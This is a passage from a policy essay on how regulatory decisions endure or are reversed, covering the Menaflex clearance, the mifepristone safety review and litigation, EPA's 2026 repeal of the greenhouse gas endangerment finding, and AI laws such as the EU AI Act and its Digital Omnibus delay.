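The court set aside the FDA's rescission and sent the matter back to the agency. Ivy had a valid clearance again, but it received no compensation for lost sales, and the court did not find that the implant worked. By then Menaflex had been off the American market for almost three and a half years. Ivy announced its first implantation in the United States on 12 November 2015, more than a year after the judgment (Orthopedics This Week, *Collagen Meniscus Implant Reaches U.S. Patients*, 2015). The medical technology company Stryker bought Ivy in September 2016 for an undisclosed sum (Orthopedics This Week, 2016). The clearance apparently still had value, but it was restored too late to save ReGen.

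On 2 May 2017, the FDA cleared a larger version of the implant and accepted the 2008 Menaflex clearance as the predicate, although it could have tried to reclassify the implant by the proper route. According to the summary published with the FDA (2017) letter, the new version needed no clinical evaluation because it differed from the old one mainly in being about 12.5% taller. In October 2024, the agency cleared RejuvaKnee, a collagen implant from a different manufacturer. Innolitics, a database of device clearances, lists RejuvaKnee as relying on the 2017 device.

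Pillard had predicted this kind of chain, though it is a chain of errors only if the 2008 decision was wrong. The original implant seems to have left the American market again. *The Current State of Meniscus Replacements* (2024), a medical review, described it as unavailable there to its authors' knowledge, and found that the available studies could not demonstrate a benefit for patients with pain after a meniscectomy. AccessGUDID, the federal device database, lists RejuvaKnee as on sale.

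## Mifepristone, an approved drug whose safety review was reopened

The FDA approved mifepristone, a drug that ends early pregnancies, in September 2000, and the approval has survived every change of government since. But the agency loosened the conditions attached to it in 2016, 2021 and 2023, and has been reconsidering them since September 2025. States that ban abortion argue in court that the conditions are now too loose, while clinics and doctors argue that they are still too strict.

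Mifepristone blocks progesterone, a hormone that a pregnancy needs to continue. The patient takes a second drug, misoprostol, a day or two later to make the uterus contract. *FDA says its safety review of abortion pill will continue* (Perrone, 2026) describes the combination as the most common form of abortion in the United States. The Center for Reproductive Rights, an advocacy group that supports access to mifepristone, says in *Louisiana v. FDA* that about 7.5 million Americans have used the drug since 2000.

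### How the FDA loosened the conditions

The FDA first restricted mifepristone under its own regulations. In 2007 Congress gave the agency a statutory tool for such restrictions, the Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), a set of conditions meant to keep a drug's benefits greater than its risks. A REMS can require training for prescribers or limit where patients can get the drug. A court ruling reprinted in Danco Laboratories' *Appendix to Application to Stay the Judgment* (2026) traces how the conditions on mifepristone changed. Danco's only product is Mifeprex, the brand-name version of the drug.

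| Condition | 2000 | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest stage of pregnancy | 7 weeks | 10 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Who may prescribe | Physicians, or others they supervise | Also nurse practitioners and similar providers | As in 2016 |
| Visits in person | Three | One | None |
| How patients get the drug | In person | In person | In person, from a certified pharmacy or by mail |
| What prescribers must report | Deaths, hospitalisations, transfusions and other serious events | Deaths | Deaths |

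Danco asked for the 2016 changes, which also cut the dose of mifepristone from 600 to 200 milligrams. The FDA relied on published studies of the newer regimen. It stopped requiring prescribers to report non-fatal complications because 15 years of reports had shown that serious harm was rare and the pattern stable. The first Trump administration left these conditions in place, and in 2019 its FDA approved GenBioPro's generic version on the same terms.

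In April 2021, during the pandemic, the FDA announced it would temporarily stop enforcing the rule that patients collect the drug in person. Janet Woodcock, the acting commissioner, wrote that recent studies did not appear to show more serious complications without the rule. The FDA made the change permanent in January 2023, after a longer review of published studies and reports in its adverse-event database. Prescribers and pharmacies must still get certified, and patients must still sign a form.

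The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Louisiana and Texas, has found fault with this evidence three times since 2023. It criticised the 2016 decision because no study had examined the changes together, although the FDA agreed that their combined effect mattered. It objected to the later decisions because the agency had treated the small number of complaints in its database as evidence of safety, after telling prescribers that they no longer had to report most complications. Danco answered that manufacturers must still report every adverse event they learn of. The judges thought this was a poor substitute for reports from prescribers, since the company has no direct contact with patients.

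The court also quoted the FDA's statement that the studies of mailing the drug were not adequate by themselves to establish its safety. That criticism seems weaker, because regulators often combine several kinds of evidence that are each inadequate alone. The missing reports are a more serious problem. The FDA gave up a source of information because the drug's safety record was good, and then had less evidence when it considered a bigger change.

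### Why conditions are easier to reopen than an approval

An approval is the FDA's finding that a drug is safe and effective for a stated use, and it entitles the maker to sell the drug. To withdraw an approval against the maker's wishes, the government must normally offer a hearing and make a finding specified in the statute, such as that new evidence shows the drug is unsafe. The health secretary can suspend an approval immediately, but only for an imminent hazard to public health.

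Congress designed the REMS to be revised. The manufacturer must periodically assess whether the conditions are working, and the FDA can require changes to keep the drug's benefits greater than its risks or to reduce the burden on the health system. Nobody therefore disputes the agency's power to reconsider mifepristone's conditions, whereas Ivy disputed its power to reconsider the Menaflex clearance.

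The approval has also been harder to attack in court. In 2022 a group of doctors who oppose abortion challenged it along with most of the later decisions, and in April 2023 a Texas judge suspended all of them. The Fifth Circuit restored the approval within a week. It later held that the doctors had probably sued too late over the 2000 approval, since the limit is normally six years, but were likely to win against the 2016 and 2021 changes. The Supreme Court threw out the whole case in 2024, finding that the doctors, who did not prescribe the drug, lacked standing because they had no injury of their own that entitled them to sue.

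So each time the FDA revised the conditions, it gave the drug's opponents a recent decision to challenge. The approval's age also protects it less than it used to. In *Corner Post*, another 2024 case, the Supreme Court held that the six-year period for suing begins when a decision injures the plaintiff, which may be long after the agency made it. Florida and Texas are now challenging the approval again.

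Reversing a change in the conditions is still disruptive once doctors and pharmacies have adapted to it. A Danco executive told the Louisiana court that, to her knowledge, no court order suspending a REMS had ever taken effect. Relying on an earlier FDA statement, she expected that Danco would have to rewrite its labels, forms and contracts and get the agency's approval before it could lawfully sell the drug again. Prescribers would probably need new certification too. Because Danco has only one product, a dispute over the conditions could threaten the company nearly as much as one over the approval.

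### The reopened review and Louisiana's lawsuit

In July 2025 the attorneys general of 22 states asked the health department to review mifepristone's safety or take it off the market until the FDA had tested it further. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and FDA commissioner Marty Makary replied on 19 September that the FDA would review the REMS. They cited a "lack of adequate consideration underlying the prior REMS approvals" and recent studies that raised safety concerns.

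Louisiana sued less than three weeks later to restore in-person dispensing, and has since used that phrase against the FDA. The state bans nearly all abortions, which the Supreme Court has allowed since its 2022 decision in *Dobbs*. Its *Complaint* (2025) argues that doctors elsewhere defeat the ban by mailing pills to thousands of Louisiana residents a year. According to the state's evidence, there were nearly 1,000 such abortions a month. The state also identified $92,000 in public health costs for two women who needed emergency care in 2025. A second plaintiff, Rosalie Markezich, alleges that her boyfriend ordered the pills from a California doctor in her name and pressured her into taking them.

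On 7 April 2026, Judge David Joseph refused to suspend the 2023 rules, although he found that Louisiana had standing, would probably win and was suffering harm that money could not repair. The FDA had not collected the data needed to decide whether in-person dispensing was necessary, and he could not decide without them either. He also gave weight to how long the country had relied on the current system. He paused the lawsuit while the FDA finished its review, told the agency to report within six months, and warned that his patience was limited.

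The Fifth Circuit disagreed on 1 May and suspended the 2023 rules nationwide. Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan reasoned that an agency could otherwise protect an unlawful rule from the courts just by promising to review it. That is a real danger, and under Joseph's approach an agency benefits from admitting fault while changing nothing. But suspending the rules would also have restored a restriction that the FDA had twice judged unnecessary, and no one had yet collected the data to show whether patients needed it.

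The order was in force for about three days before Justice Samuel Alito put it on hold, and on 14 May the full U.S. Supreme Court blocked it for the rest of the appeal. The majority in *Danco Laboratories, LLC v. Louisiana* (2026) gave no reasons. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented because he considers mailing the drug a crime under the nineteenth-century Comstock Act. Alito, also dissenting, argued that the manufacturers faced no imminent harm. He wrote that even if the courts revived the in-person rule, the FDA would probably still decline to enforce it, and nobody could easily force it to. If he is right, patients could keep getting the pills by mail even after the decision permitting it lost its legal force.

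The administration has not defended the reasoning behind the 2023 rules, and it took no position on the manufacturers' request to the Supreme Court. Yet in July it joined them in urging the Fifth Circuit not to bring back in-person dispensing, arguing that doing so would disrupt the review and "threaten chaos," according to Law360's *FDA, Drugmakers Urge 5th Circ. To Allow Abortion Pill By Mail*. A new government can weaken its predecessor's determination without rescinding it, by conceding in a letter that the work was poor and leaving private companies to defend it. Danco and GenBioPro had the money and the motive to do that, but a determination that benefits nobody in particular might have had no defender.

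A new panel of Fifth Circuit judges heard the appeal on 9 September. They pressed the state on whether it could blame the FDA for pills that other people mail into Louisiana, according to Mckendry (2026), in *Louisiana presses abortion-pill challenge before Fifth Circuit*. The answer is not obvious, because some states have "shield laws" that protect doctors who send the drug to places that ban it. Even Judge Joseph thought that these laws and ordinary policing difficulties might matter more than the FDA's rules. Georgetown Law, which tracks the case, listed no decision by mid-October, and the court appears not to have ruled since. A ruling for Louisiana would not change access immediately, because the Supreme Court's order stays in place until the justices deal with any further appeal.

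### The opposite challenge

On 23 July, between the Supreme Court's order and the September argument, a federal judge in Virginia ruled that the FDA had not justified the restrictions it kept in 2023. Whole Woman's Health, an abortion provider, had challenged the certification requirements and the patient form. Talking Points Memo's *Federal Judge Rules That FDA’s Mifepristone Restrictions Are Excessive, Unscientific and Unlawful* quotes Judge Robert Ballou's comparison of 0.65 deaths per 100,000 medication abortions with 2 per 100,000 patients for penicillin, which has no REMS. He also noted that in 2012 the FDA approved mifepristone for Cushing's syndrome, a hormonal disorder, at a higher dose and for longer use, without a REMS.

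A federal judge in Hawaii had reached a similar conclusion in October 2025. Both judges sent the matter back to the FDA, which must now compare mifepristone with drugs of similar risk and consider studies it had left out. If it considers imposing restrictions, it must also take into account what patients, doctors and pharmacists say.

These rulings conflict less with the Louisiana decisions than they seem to. Joseph and the Fifth Circuit examined a condition the FDA had dropped, while Ballou examined conditions it had kept, and an agency can give poor reasons for either choice. Under arbitrary-and-capricious review, a plaintiff on either side can win by finding a gap in the agency's explanation, so a win does not show how risky the drug is. In its next decision, the FDA will have to satisfy judges who heard opposite complaints. It also has to answer several citizen petitions, formal requests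 to the agency that together cite more than 170 publications.

### What the safety record protected

Mifepristone's long record has helped it most where someone has to prove that it is dangerous. The FDA has not proposed to withdraw the approval, and after 26 years of use the agency would need strong new evidence to do so. The low death rate also gave Judge Ballou a reason to doubt the remaining restrictions. But in the cases that threatened access most, the courts relied mainly on the time limit and on standing. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the FDA judged the drug's safety correctly.

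The drug's safety record is less useful for judging the conditions on its use, because the data were collected while those conditions applied. Until 2016 every patient was supposed to see a physician three times, so the complications reported in those years can't show how safe the drug is for someone who receives it by post. An AI model's test results have the same limit if its developer later removes a safeguard that was on during the test, because the results partly reflect that safeguard.

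Data on patients since 2021 are more relevant to mailing, but the FDA collected them less thoroughly. The Center for Reproductive Rights says research shows mifepristone is as safe when provided through telehealth as in a clinic. The FDA had acknowledged that patients who received the drug by mail might visit emergency rooms somewhat more often. Both statements can be true, because some patients go to an emergency room worried about heavy bleeding and turn out to need no treatment.

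### The FDA's new study

On 7 October, the FDA described its study to Judge Joseph in its *Federal Defendants’ Status Report* (2026). The study will compare about 100,000 women who used mifepristone with a comparison group of about the same size, counting how often each group suffered various harms and adjusting for initial differences between them. The report lists surgical abortion up to ten weeks of pregnancy as one comparison and allows for others. The data come from Sentinel, a network in which insurers and health systems keep their own records and run the FDA's analyses on them.

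The study is large enough to measure common problems. According to the FDA's 2023 label, 2.9% to 4.6% of patients who get the drug in person visit an emergency room, which would mean roughly 2,900 to 4,600 visits among 100,000 women. The study should therefore detect even a modest difference between the groups. But at the rate Judge Ballou cited, the FDA should expect fewer than one death in each group, so the study can't show which method is deadlier.

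A second analysis, called TreeScan, searches for harms that researchers did not specify in advance. It arranges diagnoses in a tree, from broad categories down to particular conditions, and tests each branch for more cases than expected. Testing so many diagnoses will produce some apparent excesses by chance. The method corrects for this, but an unexpected result would still need a separate study before the FDA could treat it as a known risk.

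The design's main weakness is that it does not clearly address the question in Louisiana's lawsuit. To find out whether collecting mifepristone in person is safer, the FDA would need to compare patients who do so with patients who get it by mail. The status report describes no such comparison, though it mentions that the agency is also gathering data outside Sentinel. A comparison with surgery shows only how the drug performs against the main alternative. Sentinel also relies heavily on insurance claims, which may miss many women who paid for mailed pills themselves.

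The FDA expects results by mid-December 2026 and a written report by March 2027. It will then decide whether to change the REMS, but has set no date for that decision.

### Science or politics

There are scientific reasons to review the drug again, whatever one's view of abortion. The way patients get it changed substantially after 2021, and prescribers had stopped reporting most complications in 2016. Judge Joseph also cited research in which emergency visits and hospital stays may have reached about 10% among women 78 to 84 days pregnant. That is beyond the ten-week limit, but opponents of telehealth can argue that a doctor who never sees the patient is more likely to misjudge how far along she is. A good study would also help supporters of mailing the drug if it is as safe by mail as they believe.

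Those who see the review as political point out that the FDA acted after pressure from attorneys general and anti-abortion groups, without announcing that its own monitoring had found a problem. Kennedy and Makary also criticised the earlier decisions before the agency had any new results. Mogensen (2026) reports in *FDA just launched a study on the abortion pill* that health experts warned the review could skip over established science. The article appeared in June, nearly nine months after Kennedy and Makary promised the review, when the study was only getting started.

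Bloomberg Government's *Abortion Pill Order Sets Clock on Long-Awaited HHS Safety Study* (2026) reported in April that abortion opponents, among others, suspected the administration of delaying the study for fear of losing votes in the midterm elections. The results are due about six weeks after the election. Alito referred in his dissent to evidence that FDA leaders had told officials to delay the work by at least six months. The FDA said in its filing that it needed time to validate the study's measures and check whether the data could support the study. Both explanations may be true.

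Opponents of the 2023 rules make a similar charge about the Biden administration, which promised after *Dobbs* to expand access to medication abortion. Judge Joseph saw evidence that the FDA had acted partly to get around state bans. That is probably not the full explanation, because the agency stopped enforcing the in-person dispensing requirement more than a year before *Dobbs*. It is still fair to say that the two administrations wanted different answers from the same agency, and that each had political reasons.

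In court, the FDA's motive will matter less than the explanation it gives in 2027. If the agency restores in-person dispensing, it will contradict its own findings from 2021 and 2023, so under *Fox* it will have to give a more detailed justification, and a comparison with surgery alone would hardly be enough. If it keeps the present rules, Louisiana can ask what the agency has learned about pills sent by mail since its leaders wrote that earlier reviews were inadequate.

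## The greenhouse gas endangerment finding, repealed after 16 years

In February 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repealed the endangerment finding on greenhouse gases that it had made in December 2009. The law firm Davis Polk describes the finding as the legal foundation for most federal regulation of greenhouse gases since 2010. EPA argued that it had never had the legal authority to make the finding, so it did not have to decide whether the finding was correct and avoided most of the work of weighing new evidence. The FDA, by contrast, expects to do that work before it decides whether to change the conditions on mifepristone again.

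### Why EPA had to decide, and what it found

Section 202(a)(1) of the Clean Air Act requires EPA's administrator to set standards for any pollutant from new vehicles that the administrator judges to add to air pollution that can "reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare." An endangerment finding is the formal judgement that a pollutant meets this test.

Nineteen environmental organisations petitioned EPA in 1999 to regulate four greenhouse gases from new vehicles. EPA refused in 2003, under President George W. Bush, arguing that greenhouse gases were not "air pollutants" under the Clean Air Act and that regulating them would be bad policy even if they were. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled against the agency by five votes to four, holding that the Act's definition of an air pollutant covers greenhouse gases. The Court left EPA to decide whether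 these emissions met the test in section 202, but the agency could decline to decide only by explaining why the science was too uncertain, not for policy reasons unconnected to the statute.

EPA asked for public comments in 2008 but left the decision to the Obama administration, which made two linked findings. *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), EPA's final repeal rule, describes both. The administrator found that six greenhouse gases in the atmosphere together endanger the public through effects such as heat waves, worse ozone pollution and rising seas. She also found that new American vehicles contribute to the problem, using data that put the country's vehicles at 4.3% of annual global emissions. EPA acknowledged that it would usually want a larger share before regulating a local pollutant, but it reasoned that excusing every small contributor to a global problem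 would leave nobody responsible for it.

### The rules that followed

The finding obliged EPA to write emission limits, though it set none itself. Between 2010 and 2024 the agency issued eight sets of greenhouse gas standards for cars, trucks and other vehicles, and relied on the 2009 finding each time. It extended the same reasoning to power plants, aircraft, and oil and gas operations under other parts of the Clean Air Act.

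Some of these extensions failed in court. In 2014 the Supreme Court largely rejected EPA's attempt to require greenhouse gas permits for factories and power plants. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it struck down a 2015 plan to shift electricity generation away from fossil fuels. The D.C. Circuit upheld the finding itself in 2012, and EPA rejected petitions to reconsider it in 2010 and 2022.

President Trump's first administration kept the finding but wrote weaker rules under it, including a 2019 replacement for the power plant plan and looser car standards in 2020. It probably did so because EPA could get much of the deregulation it wanted without repealing the finding, and because disputing the science would have meant contradicting a large factual record, which *Fox* requires an agency to justify in detail. The rulings that made a challenge to EPA's authority more promising, *West Virginia*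 and *Loper Bright*, came after that administration ended.

### The proposal and the Energy Department's report

On his first day back in office, Trump told EPA to advise on whether the finding was lawful. The agency proposed the repeal on 29 July 2025. It argued mainly that section 202 gave it no authority over climate change. As an alternative, it proposed that the administrator, Lee Zeldin, make a new finding that the science did not support the 2009 conclusions.

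EPA's scientific argument drew on a report by the Climate Working Group, five researchers convened by the Energy Department who doubted much of the mainstream view of climate risk. In September the National Academies, which advise the government on science, submitted a review concluding that the 2009 finding had been accurate and that the evidence had since grown stronger. The Energy Department disbanded the group, and a federal court found that it had violated transparency laws, according to a court filing quoted by Menton (2026) in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*.

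EPA received about 572,000 comments, and climate science was the largest subject. In the final rule, EPA dropped the scientific argument and said it was not relying on the Energy Department's report for any part of its decision, citing "concerns raised by some commenters". It explained more broadly that an agency with no power to regulate climate change has no reason to settle the science. This reasoning also meant EPA did not have to answer the scientific comments. But EPA did not accept the 2009 analysis either, and wrote that Zeldin "continues to harbor concerns" about it.

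### The arguments EPA kept

EPA now reads "air pollution" in section 202 as pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, as smog does. Greenhouse gases cause harm by warming the planet, and the agency acknowledged in 2009 that none of the health effects it cited came from direct exposure to them. EPA pointed out that it had used the section for at least 15 rules before 2009, all about local or regional pollution. It added that the administrator may not make a finding first and set standards later, as the agency did in 2009.

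The main obstacle to this reading is *Massachusetts*. EPA argues that the Court defined only "air pollutant", not "air pollution", and expressly left open whether the agency had to make a finding. It also relies on the Court's 2014 ruling that greenhouse gases need not count as pollutants in every part of the Act. These are fair points, but the petition in *Massachusetts* was entirely about climate change. If section 202 could never apply to climate change, it is hard to see why the Court told EPA to decide whether the emissions met the section's test.

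EPA also invoked the major questions doctrine, arguing that standards strict enough to push manufacturers towards electric cars would decide a question of national policy that Congress had not clearly delegated to it. As recently as 2024, the agency had argued the opposite, that setting vehicle standards under section 202 was nothing new. That earlier view has some merit, since Congress wrote the section to control vehicle emissions, whereas the plan in *West Virginia* would have reshaped the electricity market.

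EPA's remaining argument is that the standards are futile. It modelled what would happen if every vehicle in the United States stopped emitting greenhouse gases, and estimated that the world would be 0.013°C cooler by 2050 and 0.037°C cooler by 2100 than otherwise, with seas about 1.4 cm lower by 2100. The standards would achieve less, because they apply only to new vehicles and do not eliminate emissions. EPA noted that measured global temperature had varied by 0.14°C between 2016 and 2025, almost four times the effect it estimated for 2100. It concluded that such a small benefit could not justify the cost of the standards, even if the 2009 finding were valid.

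Year-to-year swings largely cancel out while added warming persists, so the comparison with recent variation is weaker than it looks. The argument would also excuse nearly any single source of emissions in any country, a problem EPA identified in 2009. When the Court decided in *Massachusetts* that the state could sue, it rejected a similar claim because agencies usually deal with very large problems a step at a time. EPA replies that a standard doesn't have to solve a problem but must make a material difference to it, as limits on smog do regardless of what other countries decide.

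### Disputing the authority instead of the science

EPA repealed the finding on the grounds that it lacked the legal authority to make it. Since *Loper Bright*, judges interpret the statute for themselves, and if Congress never gave EPA that authority, even overwhelming evidence of danger could not justify the finding. If EPA had repealed it on scientific grounds, judges would have asked whether the agency had dealt adequately with the evidence, and a later administration could have issued a new finding.

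EPA's argument that it lacked authority also let it set aside the costs to people who had relied on its rules. Commenters pointed to $211 billion of investment in electric vehicles and related technology. EPA answered that the repeal did not stop anyone from investing, and that an agency without authority could not keep the standards or even phase them out. In *Regents*, the Supreme Court had faulted Homeland Security for failing to weigh reliance when it ended DACA, but had not decided whether DACA was lawful. EPA admitted that it is unclear how much reliance matters when an agency believes its earlier action was illegal.

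A few commenters argued that EPA could not withdraw the finding at all, much as Ivy had argued about the Menaflex clearance. They cited a 2023 D.C. Circuit decision that barred EPA from withdrawing a determination to regulate a drinking water contaminant. EPA replied that the drinking water law sets a sequence of steps and deadlines that section 202 lacks. It also wrote that the election of a new administration was reason enough by itself for the agency to reassess its legal views, citing Justice Rehnquist's opinion in *State Farm*.

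The law firm Jackson Walker, in *EPA Rescinds Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding, Repeals All Vehicle GHG Standards*, describes the focus on legal authority as a strategy that the administration intends to use across the economy. The strategy appeals to a government that wants its repeal to last, but it is risky because courts judge an agency on the reasons it gave. If they reject EPA's reading of the Act, the agency cannot defend the repeal with the scientific case it dropped. Its remaining argument would be futility, which it offered as an independent reason for repealing the standards.

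The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that opposes the repeal, argues in *The Trump EPA's Endangerment Finding Repeal* that EPA is still disputing the science and has only recast its objections as legal ones. That seems right about EPA's futility argument, which depends on climate model predictions, though EPA accepted the models for this purpose. It seems wrong about the meaning of "air pollution", which a court could decide without climate data. The 2009 finding has therefore lost its legal force without EPA refuting the evidence behind it.

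### The case in the D.C. Circuit

Health and environmental groups sued on 18 February 2026, the day EPA published the rule. Their case, No. 26-1037, is now the lead case in a group of challenges. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA*, Massachusetts sued in March with 24 other states and territories, the District of Columbia and 12 local governments. Electric vehicle companies, a trade union, Native American tribes and 18 young people have also sued. The young people argue that the repeal violates their constitutional rights and religious freedom.

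The first eight months went on procedure:

- In April some challengers asked the court to put off planning the main briefs until EPA had answered four petitions to reconsider the repeal. On 22 April the court set deadlines for preliminary motions only.
- On 20 May the young people asked the court to suspend the repeal while the case continued. The other challengers took no position.
- On the same day, a group of challengers asked the court to make EPA complete its official record. EPA opposed this in June.
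- On 29 July most of the challengers asked for a 30-day pause so that EPA could consider the reconsideration petitions. EPA and the states supporting it objected.

On 5 October the court refused both the suspension and the pause. It left the dispute over the record to the judges who will decide the case, and gave the parties 30 days to propose a format for their main briefs. It does not appear to have set a date for argument since.

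The dispute over the record matters because an agency must consider comments before it decides. The challengers say EPA finished its written responses to comments after announcing the repeal, and they want the court to see the version that existed on the day of the announcement. They also say EPA wrongly left out two of their supplemental comments.

They object to the futility argument on similar grounds. In the July motion, they argued that EPA had replaced the Energy Department's report with a new analysis built on "previously undisclosed methodologies, data, assumptions, and inputs", so the public had no chance to comment on it. EPA says in the rule that it asked for comments on whether the standards made any difference, and that commenters who ran their own models got similar results. The court could accept both accounts and still find that EPA should have published its modelling first.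 If it rejected the futility argument for that reason, EPA could still defend the repeal on its reading of the Act.

### Why January 2029 matters

If the case is still open when the next president takes office in January 2029, a new government could stop defending the repeal, ask the court to pause the case, and begin restoring the finding. The states and fuel companies that have joined on EPA's side could keep defending the repeal, but they could not stop EPA from starting a new rulemaking. If the Supreme Court decided that the Act gives EPA no authority over climate change, EPA could not restore the finding unless Congress changed the law.

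Supporters of the repeal therefore want a final ruling while Trump is in office. In *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (2026), the blogger Francis Menton, one of those supporters, accuses the challengers of stalling. The challengers have reason to be wary of a quick appeal, since none of the five justices in the *Massachusetts* majority is still on the Court. But delay also hurts their cause, because the repeal took effect on 20 April and new vehicles face no federal greenhouse gas limits in the meantime.

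The D.C. Circuit took about 30 months to rule on the original finding. At that pace it would rule on the repeal in August 2028, leaving the Supreme Court too little time to hear and decide an ordinary appeal before the inauguration. A new administration would also need time to restore the finding. The repeal took almost 13 months from Trump's first instruction to the final rule, and after restoring the finding, the government would still have to write new standards and give manufacturers time to meet them.

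### What happened to the dependent rules

| Rules | Connection to the 2009 finding | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Eight sets of vehicle standards, 2010–2024 | Relied on it directly | EPA repealed them with the finding in February 2026 |
| Power plant standards of 2024 | Extended the same reasoning under section 111 of the Act | EPA repealed them on 14 September 2026; opponents have sued |
| Remaining greenhouse gas standards for power plants | Same | EPA proposed to repeal them on 14 September; comments closed on 2 November |
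| Methane limits for oil and gas operations | Same | EPA extended the deadlines; the D.C. Circuit heard a challenge in October |
| Aircraft | A 2016 finding that cited the 2009 one | Outside the February repeal |

EPA could remove all eight sets of vehicle standards at once, including the 2020 rule from Trump's first administration, because it had never made a separate finding for each. Some commenters objected that later rules had added evidence, but EPA considered this irrelevant because every rule depended on the same reading of section 202. Separate findings would have helped the standards survive a later administration that disputed the evidence, but not one that denied having the authority to set them. An AI law that made developers' duties depend on a single official finding of danger would be vulnerable to both challenges.

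The February rule did not affect limits on conventional pollutants such as nitrogen oxides, or the fuel economy standards that NHTSA runs under a different statute, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *Trump Administration Repeals Endangerment Finding*. Those standards still indirectly limit carbon dioxide, since a car that burns less fuel emits less of it.

Power plants needed their own rulemaking because EPA regulates them under a different section. The agency now proposes to conclude that this section does not authorise greenhouse gas limits on power plants either (Jones, 2026, *EPA Power Repeal Draws New Court Challenges*). Health and environmental groups challenged the September repeal within three days. They argue that EPA dropped legally required limits without replacing them (Jones, 2026, *EPA Power Repeal Faces Health Group Lawsuit*).

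The argument against federal authority has also caused trouble for the administration in a Supreme Court case scheduled for argument on 5 October. Boulder, Colorado, is seeking billions of dollars from fossil fuel companies for their part in climate change. The Justice Department sided with the companies and told the justices that the Clean Air Act makes EPA, not state courts, the main regulator of greenhouse gas emissions. As Chemnick (2026) explains in *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump's next climate rollback*, that position is hard to reconcile with EPA's claim that the Act gives it no such role. The department noted in its brief that EPA had not repealed its finding for power plants. Three weeks before the scheduled argument, EPA proposed to drop all remaining greenhouse gas standards for those plants.

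## Statutes: the EU AI Act, US state laws and bills in Congress

People who want AI safety rules to last usually recommend putting them in statute, which makes sense where the alternative is an executive order. Forbes' *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (2026), for example, calls for legislation that "survives changes in administration". But since 2024 legislators have postponed, weakened or replaced several AI laws before the main duties took effect, mostly without any change of government. A statute can also stay in force for decades while officials abandon a determination they made under it, as the repeal of the endangerment finding showed.

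### Certificates under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI, sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, and puts its heaviest requirements on "high-risk" systems. These are AI systems in products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts (Annex I), and systems for sensitive uses, such as hiring, exam marking, credit scoring and policing (Annex III).

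Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements for areas such as risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. For most Annex III uses, the provider does the check itself, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. A "notified body", an independent testing organisation designated by a national authority, takes part mainly when a biometric system does not follow official standards, or when a product such as a medical device already needed outside certification. In most cases no outsider decides that the system is safe, so a new government has no certificate to withdraw.

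Article 44 limits a notified body's certificate to four years for Annex III systems and five for Annex I products. The provider can renew it after a fresh assessment. If the notified body finds that the system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate unless the provider fixes the problem by a set deadline. The body must act proportionately and give reasons, and the provider must be able to appeal.

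These rules protect certificates from politics fairly well. Notified bodies are often private companies, and a minister who distrusts a certificate cannot cancel it. National authorities can order a non-compliant system off the market, and under Article 82 they can also act against a compliant one that still presents a risk. But they must tell the European Commission and the other member states, and the Commission decides whether the measure was justified. A government could also withdraw a notified body's designation. The body's existing certificates can then stay valid for nine months if the authorities in the provider's country see no risk and another body takes responsibility for them.

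The four-year limit on certificates may matter less for AI than the rule on changes. A provider needs a new assessment whenever it substantially modifies a system, unless it planned the changes and documented them in the original assessment. Most AI developers will probably make a modification that requires a new assessment well before the certificate expires.

As enacted, Article 111 of the EU AI Act exempted high-risk systems sold before 2 August 2026 unless their design changed significantly afterwards. Those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same, and developers of general-purpose models released before August 2025 have until August 2027. The exemption is fair to firms that invested before the rules applied, but it means some older systems may never be assessed. It also gives providers a reason to launch early and then avoid redesigning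 a product, even where a redesign would make it safer.

### The Digital Omnibus

The high-risk duties were supposed to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for Annex I products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The amendment to the AI Act came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

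The Commission proposed the delay because European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that providers would use to show compliance, and many member states were late in appointing enforcement authorities. Companies had also lobbied hard for a delay. A change of government does not explain the proposal, since Ursula von der Leyen was president of the Commission both then and in 2021, when it proposed the Act.

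A temporary delay can permanently affect particular products. The Commission's proposal moved the cut-off in Article 111 to match the new dates, so a system launched during the extra months would be exempt from the high-risk duties until its maker significantly redesigned it.

The omnibus postponed the duties that had not yet taken effect and left most of what already applied unchanged. The bans have been in force since February 2025, and legislators added one on apps that make fake nude images of people. The duties on general-purpose models, which began in August 2025, also stayed in place. The Commission proposed no change to the time limits in Article 44.

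Repealing the whole Act would be much harder than revoking an American executive order. The Commission would have to propose it, and the European Parliament and a qualified majority of governments (normally 55% of member states, representing 65% of the EU's population) would have to agree. No single national election could bring that about. But the EU can change a statute quickly when its institutions agree, as the omnibus took just over eight months from proposal to law.

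### Canada's lapsed bill and surviving directive

Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27. It would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems. Bill C-27 was still in committee on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and ended the parliamentary session, so the bill lapsed.

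The Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a more modest measure than the bill, stayed in force when the bill died and when Mark Carney succeeded Trudeau. The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee, issued the directive in 2019. It requires federal departments to rate an automated system on a four-level scale of impact before using it in administrative decisions. Systems with higher ratings need more outside review and human involvement.

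The bill never became a statute, and the Treasury Board could rescind the directive without asking Parliament, so the Canadian case doesn't show that directives last longer than statutes. The directive has also never been tested under a hostile government, because the Liberals have been in power since before it existed. The case does show that officials who wait for a statute may end up with nothing, while a modest rule adopted in the meantime can last for years. But the directive binds only the government, so Canada still had no equivalent for private developers after the bill died.

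### California, New York and Colorado

American states have passed AI laws much faster than Congress. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of state AI laws rose from one in 2016 to 131 in 2024.

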